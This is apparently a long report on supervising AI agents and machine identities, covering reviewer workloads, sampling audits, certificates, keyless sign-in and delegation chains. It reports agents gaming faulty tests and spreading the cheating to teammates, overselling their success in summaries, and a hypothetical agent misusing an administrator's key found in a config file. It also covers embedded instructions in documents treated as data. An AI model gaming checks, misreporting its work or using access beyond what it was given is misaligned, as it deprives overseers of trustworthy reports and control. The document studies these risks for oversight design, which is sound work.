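*AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, the research blog of the software-analytics company Jellyfish, appears to show a far steeper decline in human involvement as turns get longer. People were involved for at most 30% of the time in 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest. Much of this decline follows from how Jellyfish defines a turn. A turn ends when a person steps in, so it can become long only if people mostly leave the agent alone. Some of the longest turns also involved little work. In one, the agent waited more than three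 hours for an automated build.

### How many agents one person directs

A person who answers every prompt can follow perhaps one or two agents. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. One night he started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague can review before anyone adopts them.

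Zhou may not be unusual among heavy users. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 developers with extensive experience of running more than two sessions in parallel, and ten of them had run parallel sessions over 30 times. All 14 worked at one research organisation and took part because of this experience, so the study doesn't show how common the practice is. Counting sessions understates the number of agents, because in 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent passed at least one task to a sub-agent.

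Anthropic has documented much larger teams of agents in two projects on Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. The aim was to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In August 2026, dozens of agents did this in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the human mathematical guidance consisted of occasional messages from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about priorities, such as which part to finish soon.

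According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics and no code except the one-line statement of the theorem. Agents usually checked one another's intermediate statements before working on them and caught several false ones. Lean then checked the finished proof of about 13 million lines.

That one line mattered because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. A separate program confirmed that the line matched the version in Lean's main public library. Nobody had to read the 13 million lines to know that the theorem was proved.

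*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, one of which led the other 999. The agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher. The lead agent received 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue. People had chosen 60 statements to prove, supplied 47 results from the earlier proof and set up the environment. Each agent worked without internet access, and software checked every command and file edit before it ran.

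| Work | Agents | What people checked or decided | What software checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunsman, on live infrastructure | One session at a time | Each action | Limits on the agent's tools |
| Zhou, on ordinary code | Three or four sessions | Progress now and then; finished code | Each potentially risky action |
| Fermat proof, August 2026 | Dozens | The goal, priorities and finished result | Every step of the proof |
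| Fermat proof, November 2026 | 1,000 | The task and set-up, beforehand | Every command, edit and step of the proof |

The November run does not show that one person can supervise 1,000 agents, because no researcher steered the team while it worked. That arrangement suited an unusual task. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, and the agents had no internet access, so they could do little harm outside the experiment. A company that let 1,000 agents answer customers or change user accounts would have no program like Lean to confirm that each decision was right.

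How many agents one person supervises therefore depends heavily on how much damage a mistake would do and whether software can check the result. Kunsman uses the same product as Zhou but goes back to checking individual actions when an error could take down a live system.

### What people stop seeing

These records show people paying less attention to single actions and more to the beginning and end of the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the task, and continue as they verify the work. The change no longer depends only on users' choices, because Anthropic made its checker the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps on several subscription plans. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions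 than under the old default.

People still approve some actions themselves. Zhou returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, because the comments go out in his name. At the health technology company Garner Health, platform engineering manager Evan Magnussen configured the checker not to approve messages to other people. These exceptions are sensible, but they cover only dangers that someone anticipated. The attempt to publish a report on a public site started as an ordinary upload, and few people would have made an exception for that.

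Developers are also handing over the review of finished work to agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that review was the supervisory task developers most often gave to other agents. Some still read the code after several rounds of automated review because, as one put it, "agents and humans catch different types of errors." An obvious reason to delegate review is the amount of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) warned that agents' output quickly exceeds what people can review thoroughly.

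Some evidence suggests that lightly supervised code is worse. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, a scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written at least 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote it together and 0.12 where people wrote it all. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's output in the first group and 55.9% in the mixed group, which could mean that the code was better or that developers scrutinized it less.

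The difference in weaknesses may be partly an artefact. The rate for all code was only 0.13. If that is an average over all lines, code written almost entirely by agents made up at most about 6% of the lines, although it came from 41% of sessions, and people must have added far more lines per session. If many of those lines were data or copied files, in which a scanner finds little, the rate for human code would be misleadingly low.

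Even a thorough review of finished code misses much of what an agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that running a command or reading a secret may leave no trace in a code change. Suppose an agent repairing a failing test finds an administrator's key in a configuration file, uses it to copy customer records for the test, and then submits five corrected lines. The reviewer sees only those lines, because the use of the key is recorded only in the logs, under the name of the key's owner.

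Reviewers can't rely on an agent's own summary of its work. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions. That share is small, but a reviewer who reads only the summary can't identify those sessions.

Reviewing finished work also comes too late to stop actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions taken through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions overnight would take about eight irreversible ones before anyone reviewed its work in the morning.

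## How much review people can do

Reviewer hours limit how much people can check. The hours needed per year are roughly the number of items (identities, permissions or actions) multiplied by the number of times each is reviewed per year and the hours per decision.

A company with 10,000 employees would have 1.09 million machine identities at the average Palo Alto Networks reported, 109 per employee. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds once a year would take about 9,100 hours. About five full-time staff could do this, each working 1,800 hours a year.

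Thirty seconds per identity is only enough time to answer a crude question, such as whether anyone still uses the account. In a proper access review, the reviewer checks each permission. If each identity has ten permissions and is reviewed every quarter, there are 40 times as many decisions, and the company needs about 200 reviewers, or 2% of its workforce. If all employees shared the work equally, each would spend about 36 hours a year on it.

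The ten permissions, the 30 seconds and the working year are all assumptions, and the ratio of 109 is itself doubtful.

| Identities per employee | Decisions per identity per year | Time per decision | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 1 | 30 seconds | 5 |
| 109 | 40 | 30 seconds | 202 |
| 17 (Veza's ratio) | 40 | 30 seconds | 31 |
| 109 | 40 | 2 minutes | 807 |

The time per decision is the hardest input to guess. The students in Baumer and colleagues' experiment needed only about 10 seconds per permission, but they had a page with all the answers. Finding out who owns backup-job could take someone an hour. Even so, a large company willing to pay for the work could manage most of these totals.

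### Approving every action

Suppose the same company has 79 AI agents per employee, the average in the same survey. Suppose also that each agent takes 20 consequential actions a day, such as sending a message, changing a record or spending money, and that a person needs 10 seconds to approve each one. The company would then have 15.8 million approvals a day. Handling them would take about 5,500 people working eight-hour days on nothing else, or almost four and a half hours a day from every employee.

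| Agents per employee | Actions per agent per day | Time per approval | Share sent to a person | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 20 | 10 seconds | All | 5,486 |
| 79 | 20 | 33 seconds | All | 18,104 |
| 9 | 20 | 10 seconds | All | 625 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 seconds | All | 69 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 seconds | All | 3,472 |
| 79 | 20 | 10 seconds | 1% | 55 |
| 79 | 20 | 33 seconds | 1% | 181 |

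The figure of 79 agents is probably much too high, and the row with nine uses the rough upper limit from Microsoft's registry. With one quiet agent per employee, approving everything would take each person a little over three minutes a day, which is manageable. It becomes unmanageable when people have many agents or busy ones, and even a single agent working through the night can produce too much for one person to approve.

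Ten seconds is also optimistic. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people let the fewest harmful requests through when using a display that took them 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, the company would need more reviewers than it has employees. Reading everything an agent writes would take far longer. *ParallelPilot* cites an Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single task. An adult would need more than 13 minutes to read that at average speed.

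Sending only 1% of actions to a person brings the number of reviewers down to 55, but the achievable percentage depends on how many actions are doubtful and how well software can pick them out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, the company would need between 1,600 and 2,200 reviewers. Approving an action is a different job from improving finished work, so the percentages don't transfer directly, but they suggest that 1% may be too low.

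OpenAI's illustrative figures for its coding agent are more encouraging, because the automatic reviewer denied only 0.07% of actions. If people reviewed only the denied actions, four people would be enough for this company, but they would never see a harmful action that the automatic reviewer had allowed.

These totals don't measure how well people review. People in the experiments missed a large share of what they should have stopped, so 5,500 reviewers could approve 15.8 million actions a day and still let through many of the bad ones.

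### How many agents one person can serve

Robot engineers approach the same problem by asking how many robots one operator can look after. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* calculates this number by dividing the time a robot makes progress after a command (activity time) by the time the operator needs to deal with it (interaction time). If a robot works for 60 seconds after each command and a command takes the operator 10 seconds, one person can keep six robots busy.

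An agent that takes 20 consequential actions in an eight-hour day needs an approval every 24 minutes, or 1,440 seconds. At 10 seconds per approval, one person could serve 144 agents. Dividing the company's 790,000 agents by 144 gives 5,486 reviewers again, because both methods use the same arithmetic.

*FleetScape* (2026) used the formula to choose how many drones to give each pilot in a study. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs, which took about 5 seconds of the pilot's attention, and the rest took 38 to 51 seconds. These figures imply 9 to 12 drones per pilot, close to the 8 to 12 robots that *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites from earlier research.

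People who supervise coding agents manage far fewer than 144. Eight of the 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* usually ran three sessions at once. One who ran five or six reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

Part of the reason is that ten seconds leaves out most of the work. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Clicking "approve" is only the last of these. Choosing a robot and recalling what it was doing also take longer as the number of robots grows, so an operator with twice as many robots has more than twice the work.

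Better displays help a little. When 16 developers used the *ParallelPilot* dashboard, they finished short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more confident that their interventions had put an agent back on course.

The formula also assumes that machines never have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this with a simulation in which an operator supervised four military drones. A drone might wait because the operator was busy with another one or had not noticed that it needed help. Their version of the formula is:

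fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Including waiting time reduced the number of drones an operator was predicted to handle by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. The number still fell by 36% when the drones handled routine work and operators dealt only with exceptions. If agent reviewers also lost 36% of their capacity, the company would need 86 of them instead of 55. The figure of 55 also assumes that reviewers never pause, but Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

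Average workloads also hide busy periods. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that an operator helping ten laboratory robots would be occupied between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these figures don't limit how many robots could need help at once. If a login service failed, all the agents using it could get stuck in the same minute.

Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or about 43 cars each. With more than 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of staff time per ride. Some of the cars must be parked or charging, so each assistant serves fewer than 43 at a time. Keeping that many assistants on duty around the clock takes at least four times as many employees.

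Outsiders know little about what the assistants do. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven companies, including Waymo, asking among other things how often people intervene, and complained of a "stunning lack of transparency". Waymo's ratio is possible because the car makes nearly all its own decisions and asks for advice only occasionally, whereas an assistant who had to approve every turn could barely serve one car.

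### One decision for a thousand identities

A reviewer can save time by reviewing templates, much as an operator saves time by sending one command to many robots. If a cloud platform starts 1,000 copies of a web server from one template, each copy gets its own identity but all have the same permissions, so a reviewer can judge those permissions once.

The number of distinct permission sets therefore matters more than the number of identities. If the company's 1.09 million identities came from 10,900 templates, each used 100 times, the quarterly review would take two people instead of 200. A more careful review, with half an hour for each template every quarter, would take 12. But if one in ten identities had a unique permission set instead of a template, those 109,000 alone would need 20 reviewers at the original speed, more than the templates would need even with the careful review.

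Grouping works only if the permissions are the same. Permission to "read all files" is harmless on a test server but a serious risk on the payroll server, so a permission set has to specify the data it covers. Copies can also become different over time, for example when an engineer gives one extra access during an emergency. Software can compare each copy with its template and send only the differences to a person. Someone or something must still check whether each copy is needed, and a mistake in approving the template affects all 1,000 copies.

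Agents are harder to review because two agents with the same permissions can receive different instructions. Suppose a shop runs 1,000 customer service agents from a template that lets each issue refunds of up to $200. Their managers tell some to settle complaints quickly and others to keep costs down. Someone reviewing access will see the same permissions for every agent, even though the agents will treat customers very differently.

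An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggests how much a small difference in instructions can matter. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Among agents placed in a team but with no teammates' work to look at yet, 4 of 68 cheated. Among agents who worked alone and whose instructions had one extra sentence, saying that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

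The agents were part of a team in only one of the two groups, so the sentence may not explain the whole gap. But both groups used the same model and had the same rule against cheating. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) also cites evidence that small changes to a prompt can alter how often a model misbehaves.

One decision can therefore cover a whole group of agents only if the company could accept the worst that any of them might do with its permissions. Agents that can only read public product pages easily meet this condition, but the refund agents may not. A $200 limit looks safe for one refund, but 1,000 agents each making 20 refunds of that size would pay out $4 million a day. The reviewer would need to add a limit for the whole group.

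Companies can also reuse instructions, which gives reviewers fewer texts to read. *The Work Behind Delegation* found that developers turn guidance they keep repeating into reusable assets. But each agent still receives its own task and reads its own documents, and the task or the documents can change what the agent does.

### What a sample can find

A company that can't check every identity can check some at random. If a share p of identities is faulty, the chance that n random checks include at least one faulty identity is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one in 1,000 identities is faulty, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of including a faulty one. At 30 seconds each, those checks take 25 hours.

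How well 3,000 checks work depends on how common the fault is and hardly at all on the size of the company. They work about as well for ten million identities as for one million.

| Faulty identities among 1 million | Chance that 3,000 random checks include one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

Sampling can therefore reveal a bad habit, such as a team that gives every new service account administrator rights, but it is almost useless for finding one dangerous credential. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad credential among a million, the company would have to check 950,000 of them. If Cloudflare had 2,000 credentials in all, checking 100 at random would have had only a 19% chance of including any of the four it missed.

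If 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 identities is faulty, but it could still have about 1,000 faulty ones. This also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they check. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one fault when one in 1,000 identities is faulty falls from 95% to 78%, and the company needs about 6,000 checks to get back to 95%.

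Checking a sample also corrects few faults directly. If 1,090 of the company's identities are faulty, 3,000 checks will find about three. Those three are valuable if they lead reviewers to a faulty template, because fixing it may correct hundreds more.

It makes sense to check the most powerful identities individually and sample the rest. Veza found that about 0.01% of machine identities controlled 80% of cloud resources. If the same share held at the company, it would have about 109 such identities. Spending an hour on each one every three months would take one reviewer about a quarter of a working year.

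### Faults that spread

A random sample works even if faults come in clusters, but auditors often take a more convenient sample, such as every identity belonging to a few teams. Suppose there are 1,000 teams with 100 identities each, and all the faulty identities belong to one team. A random sample of 3,000 identities would almost certainly include some faulty ones. Checking all 3,000 identities in 30 teams would have only a 3% chance of including the right team.

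Clusters are common among ordinary identities because people copy settings. Nearly every organisation in Datadog's data left Azure's AI service set to create long-lived keys. Agents can also copy one another while they work, so a fault may spread between checks.

Vaid tested this with networks of 256 agents, all working on the same problem with a faulty test. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, a gap that would not be expected if agents chose independently. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

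Random checks are most likely to reveal cheating after it has spread. If a reviewer checks ten random agents in each round, and only one of 256 agents cheats at the start, the reviewer has about a 4% chance of picking it. The chance of picking at least one cheater rises to 69% when 11% of agents cheat, and to 97% when 30% do.

Rejecting bad work only partly helps if other agents can still see it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked much better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. A person who rejects faulty work should therefore also tell the other agents about the fault. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the shared record also helps.

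Starting again with a fresh agent may help too. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rate was 39%.

Cheating did not spread everywhere. In the networks that worked on a different problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The network experiment used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem, so it is unclear how readily an agent would copy a teammate that used an administrator's key to get past a blocked step. The results do show that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together, since the model in the networks had cheated in only 7% of cases when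 it worked alone.

### Who pays for the checking

Creating a machine identity takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, but a person has to spend time checking it. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 30-second decision costs 50 cents, and 40 decisions a year cost $20 per identity. The company in the example would spend almost $22 million a year.

When checking an item costs much more than creating it, making creation cheaper barely increases the number of items a company can create and check. *NOVA* (2026), a study of how AI discovers new knowledge, calculates this number by dividing a fixed budget by the combined cost of creating and checking one item. If each item costs 5 cents to create and 50 cents to check, a $1 million budget covers about 1.8 million items. If creation were free, the same budget would cover only 2 million.

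*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is the reviewer's wage times the delay before a mistake becomes apparent, divided by the reviewer's experience. A task is safe to automate when a machine does it more cheaply than a person and the check costs less than the company is willing to pay. As machines improve, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

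With the backup job, for example, a broken backup can go unnoticed for months. The company can shorten that delay to a few hours by restoring a backup every night as a test.

Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will often find it profitable to use agents without checking them, because part of the harm falls on others. Suppose an identity has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a breach that costs the company $1 million and its customers $2 million. A $20 review that prevented the breach would save the company only $10 on average, so the company would skip it, even though the review would save $30 when the customers' losses are included. The theft of Drift's tokens is an example of harm falling on others, since hundreds of Salesloft's customers may have lost data. Contracts, liability and the fear of losing customers can make a company take some of these losses into account.

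People may also stop checking suddenly. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), each further degree of care takes more effort than the last, and a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can lead a worker to stop checking delegated work. This would fit the behaviour of coding-agent users who turn off permission prompts altogether, although they may simply find the prompts annoying.

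The claim that checking must remain scarce is less secure. Catalini and colleagues count checking as human work only while nobody has found a way to measure the result. Once a program can do the check, they reclassify it as execution, so the shortage of human checking partly follows from their definition. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a related argument about companies that buy AI services. If checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools, it should get easier as the tools improve. The Fermat proof that Lean checked shows how much tools can do, but only where people can state exactly what counts as correct.

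More checking of AI agents can leave people worse off overall unless it also prevents enough harm to others, according to a model by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements. In the model, agents sometimes divert computing power from useful work to tasks their owners did not want, and owners can pay for checks that discourage this. If every company checks more, useful production grows and wages rise. These changes reduce the profit each company expected from its own checks and weaken agents' incentive to do useful work.

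Pinter still finds a case for coordinated action. If companies moved a little money from AI capacity to checking, they would run somewhat fewer agents and check them better. The agents would divert less computing power, and the risk of harm to everyone would fall without a loss of useful output. This result comes from a theoretical model whose main parameter values are guesses from four AI models, so it can't show how large the benefit would be.

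Academic publishing provides evidence of what people do when they have more to check. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) models the share of work that gets checked. Suppose software can check 20% of items and people have time for half of the rest, for a total of 60%. If the volume doubles and people have no more time, the total falls to 40%. Gan compared this model with the record of ICLR, a large AI research conference where submissions had increased. The share checked did not fall, and papers still received about four reviews each. But the reviews became shorter after 2022, and reviewers reported less confidence in them.

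Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, and reviewers may have lost confidence for other reasons, such as having to judge papers outside their field. Still, reviewers of machine identities could respond to growing numbers in the same way, finishing every review on time but spending less time on each. A company that counts only completed reviews would not notice this, so it should also record how long each one takes.

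## Automated controls and the duties that still need a person

Reviewers' time is limited, so organisations are automating some of the work of managing machine identities. This is already well advanced for the certificates that prove a website's identity, and for the automated systems that build and publish software. The work is harder to automate for AI agents, because a person still has to decide what they should be allowed to do.

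### Certificates that renew themselves

A public web certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real example.com. Certificate authorities and browser makers set the rules for these certificates through the CA/Browser Forum. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cut the longest permitted life of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted for the change, as did 25 of the 30 certificate authorities that took part, and the other five abstained. According to Richard Hicks' *47-Day TLS Certificates*, the limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

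A certificate is accurate on the day an authority issues it, but the website can later change hands, or a thief can copy its private key. The authority can then revoke the certificate, but this protects people only if somebody reports the problem, the authority acts and browsers learn of the revocation. The CA/Browser Forum says that revocation often fails, even where its rules require it within 24 hours, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. Similarly, most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian retested stayed valid until an owner acted.

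Shorter certificate lifetimes make manual renewal impractical. Palo Alto Networks estimates that 1,000 certificates take about 4,000 hours of work a year now and would take 48,000 under the 47-day limit. It prints these figures among its survey results, but they probably did not come from the survey. CyberArk's *TLS and the Cost of Doing Nothing* (December 2025) gave the same 48,000-hour figure before the survey began and used it to argue for the kind of automation CyberArk sells.

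The total assumes that each renewal takes four hours and that companies that now renew once a year will have to renew every month. Monthly renewal is realistic, because a careful company does not wait for the last day. If renewals increased only in proportion to the shorter limit, by a factor of about 8.5 (398 ÷ 47), the total would be 34,000 hours. The four-hour figure is more doubtful, because people get faster at a job they repeat every month. Even at one hour per renewal, 1,000 certificates would take 12,000 hours a year, the work of more than six full-time staff.

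In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 28% of organisations said they had fully automated the work and another 43% had automated part of it. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes how a non-profit certificate authority does this:

1. A program on the web server creates a pair of keys for its account with the authority and asks for permission to manage certificates for example.com.
2. The authority replies with a challenge, such as putting a particular file at a particular address on the site.
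3. The program puts the file there. The authority fetches it from several places on the internet, so an attacker who tampers with one route can't easily fake the result.
4. The program sends a signed request containing the public key for the new certificate. The authority checks the signatures and issues the certificate.
5. Before the certificate expires, the program goes through the process again.

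Let's Encrypt has issued 90-day certificates since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people who still renewed by hand. Let's Encrypt now also offers six-day certificates.

Automated renewal can also fail. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* warns that a program set to renew certificates every 60 days will renew them too late once the default lifetime drops to 45 days in February 2028. The website would then have no valid certificate for 15 days out of every 60. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime and setting up an alert for missed renewals.

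The renewal program is also a machine identity that someone has to manage. Its account key can be used to request and revoke certificates for the site, and in some set-ups the program can also change the DNS records that direct visitors to the site's servers. Let's Encrypt has been working on a method in which an administrator sets a single DNS record once, so that the program no longer needs access to change them.

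Certificate renewal is easy to automate because the certificate authority only needs to check that the applicant controls the domain. It doesn't check whether the website is still needed, so software can keep renewing the certificate of an abandoned test site for years. An engineer who had to renew it by hand might have wondered what it was for. There is no similar test for whether a backup job should still be able to read the customer table, because the answer depends on what the company wants the job to do.

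### Sign-in without a stored key

A build pipeline automatically tests new code and puts it into service. To do this, it has to sign in to the company's cloud account. Traditionally, an engineer created a long-lived key in the cloud and saved a copy in the pipeline's settings, where an attacker might find it.

GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes what is often called keyless sign-in, which replaces keys that someone has to store and rotate. An administrator first tells the cloud provider which pipelines to trust and what each may do. Whenever a job runs, GitHub produces a signed statement naming the code repository, branch, workflow and user who started it. The pipeline sends this statement to the cloud provider, which checks it against the administrator's conditions and returns a credential that works only for that job. The sample statement in GitHub's documentation expires five minutes after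 GitHub issues it.

Datadog measured how organisations that use GitHub's pipelines sign in to each of the three large clouds. For AWS, the share that used only keyless sign-in rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026.

| Cloud, 2026 | Only keyless sign-in | Both methods | Only long-lived keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

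Azure has the smallest share of organisations that use only keyless sign-in, but 57% of its organisations use it somewhere, compared with 35% in Google Cloud. The percentages count organisations rather than pipelines, so a company with 99 keyless pipelines and one old key falls under "both methods". That category can hide a lot of progress, but it is still a fair warning, because a thief needs only one key and Datadog's figures on old keys also suggest that companies modernise new programs first.

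With keyless sign-in, an administrator has to exercise judgement when writing the conditions for issuing a credential. If the administrator trusts every repository in the company instead of one, anybody who can create a repository may be able to obtain the credential. Short-lived credentials also give little protection against an attacker who is already inside the pipeline. Datadog notes that malware of the Shai-Hulud family collects short-lived cloud credentials too, and attackers can use them until they expire.

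Organisations can reduce that danger by limiting where a credential works, as Okta did with its Salesforce connections. In AWS, 55% of organisations in Datadog's data had at least one rule that accepted requests only from trusted accounts or networks, up from 40% a year earlier. Most attached the rules to individual storage areas. Only 2.3% used the type of policy that an administrator can apply to many accounts at once, so an overlooked storage area may have no such rule.

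### Registries and separate identities for agents

An administrator can't decide in advance what an agent will need, as they can for a build pipeline. Proposed controls for agents are therefore meant to record what a person has authorised and limit the agent to it.

The simplest proposal is a registry like Microsoft's Agent 365, with a named owner for every agent. NIST reports that many technology vendors are building other registries. Someone reviewing an agent's access can start by asking its listed owner. A registry can also help when an owner leaves. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, an existing standard for creating, changing and removing accounts across many systems, could be used for agents too.

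A registry is much less useful for an agent that has no identity of its own. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Disabling a shared key stops every agent that uses it, so an administrator has good reason to delay. NIST adds that agents on employees' own computers are hard to manage from a central list.

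South also points out that AI agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing, as a person would, bypass the controls companies place on connections between programs.

### One delegation, from start to cancellation

OAuth works well when one person authorises one agent, but agents also pass work to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that asks a ticketing agent to do part of a developer's task. With OAuth, this would require several nested tokens, whose contents could not change after the server issued them.

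Ibrahim and Li propose that a central system should keep a record of who has delegated what to whom and consult it at every request. A delegation can carry conditions, for example that an agent may read an employee's mailbox only inside the company network. Agents can act only under a user's delegation, and each handover must narrow the authority. If the user may do everything in the set U, and the delegations along the chain allow the sets D₁, D₂ and so on, the last agent may do only what is in all of them:

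permitted actions = U ∩ D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ

Adding an agent to the chain can make this set of permissions smaller but never larger. If the user loses a permission, every agent in the chain loses it too.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that prepares a report from company records, has it reviewed and sends it to someone outside the company. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to send a courier company a report on October's late deliveries. The manager can read all the shop's records and email anyone, but the agent needs far less access for this task.

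| Step | What the system allows | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The manager starts the report agent | Reading October's delivery records, writing a draft, and emailing an approved report to the courier's account manager, until 5 p.m. | Payment details, other months, other recipients |
| The report agent asks a review agent to check the draft | Reading the draft and returning comments, for 10 minutes | The delivery records, any email |
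| The report agent tries to have an outside service draw the charts | Drawing them on the shop's own system | Uploading the records, because the manager did not permit it |
| The manager approves the final text | Sending that version once | Sending an altered version or a second copy |

The manager makes one decision at the start and another before the report leaves the company, and software enforces the limits in between. Each step needs its own permission because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, access to a document does not necessarily include authority to send it to anyone.

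They also separate information from authority. If a delivery note contains the words "send a copy to this address", the agent may use the facts in the note, but it may not treat those words as permission to add a recipient. It may take the account manager's email address from the company directory, because the shop manager has already approved that recipient.

The first row of the table is the hardest to write, because few managers would list the permissions correctly and it may not be clear at noon what the agent will need. Some research systems let the agent propose a plan and then choose the permissions that the plan requires. The choice of plan also matters, since a plan that draws the charts locally needs less authority than one that uploads the records. But if the agent later finds that half of October's records are in another database, the system must either refuse access or send the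 manager another prompt.

Other proposals keep the credential away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which a separate program holds the credential, the user approves an exact description of an operation, and the program carries out only the operation that matches. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore can't steal the credential from it. The user still has to understand the description, and the experiments on approval prompts suggest that this is far from certain.

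Suppose the manager learns that the account manager has left the courier company, and cancels the task. The report agent and any review agent must stop, and any unsent email must not go out. If the services accept tokens without contacting the issuer, the agents can continue until their tokens expire, which takes at most 10 minutes with 10-minute tokens and about five on average. If every service checks with a central system before each action, access ends almost immediately, but all the work stops whenever that system fails.

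Cancelling a chain of delegations gets more complicated when people share agents. The same review agent might also be checking a report for the finance department. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called VERA, which treats delegations as links in a network. Cancelling the shop manager's link removes the access that depended on it, but the review agent keeps the access the finance department gave it.

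Even if revocation works perfectly, the report agent may still be able to read a copy of the records that it saved earlier. If the mail server failed to confirm an earlier attempt to send the report, the agent may have no record of whether the email went out. Besides a way to cancel tokens, the company therefore needs a list of running agents, saved copies and unfinished actions.

### What is available and what is still on paper

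| Task | Available now | Draft or research |
|---|---|---|
| Listing agents and owners | Vendors' registries | NIST's planned practice guide |
| Proving which program is calling | SPIFFE, a standard that gives running programs short-lived credentials | AIMS, a draft that would add identities and life cycles for agents |
| Passing authority from a person to one agent | OAuth | Clearer records of who is acting for whom |
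| Passing authority along a chain | Mostly custom arrangements | Transaction Tokens; Ibrahim and Li's system |
| Setting permissions for one task | Detailed OAuth requests, if the service supports them | Permissions chosen from an agent's plan |
| Cancelling authority | Short expiry; revoking single tokens | Revocation through a whole chain, as in VERA |

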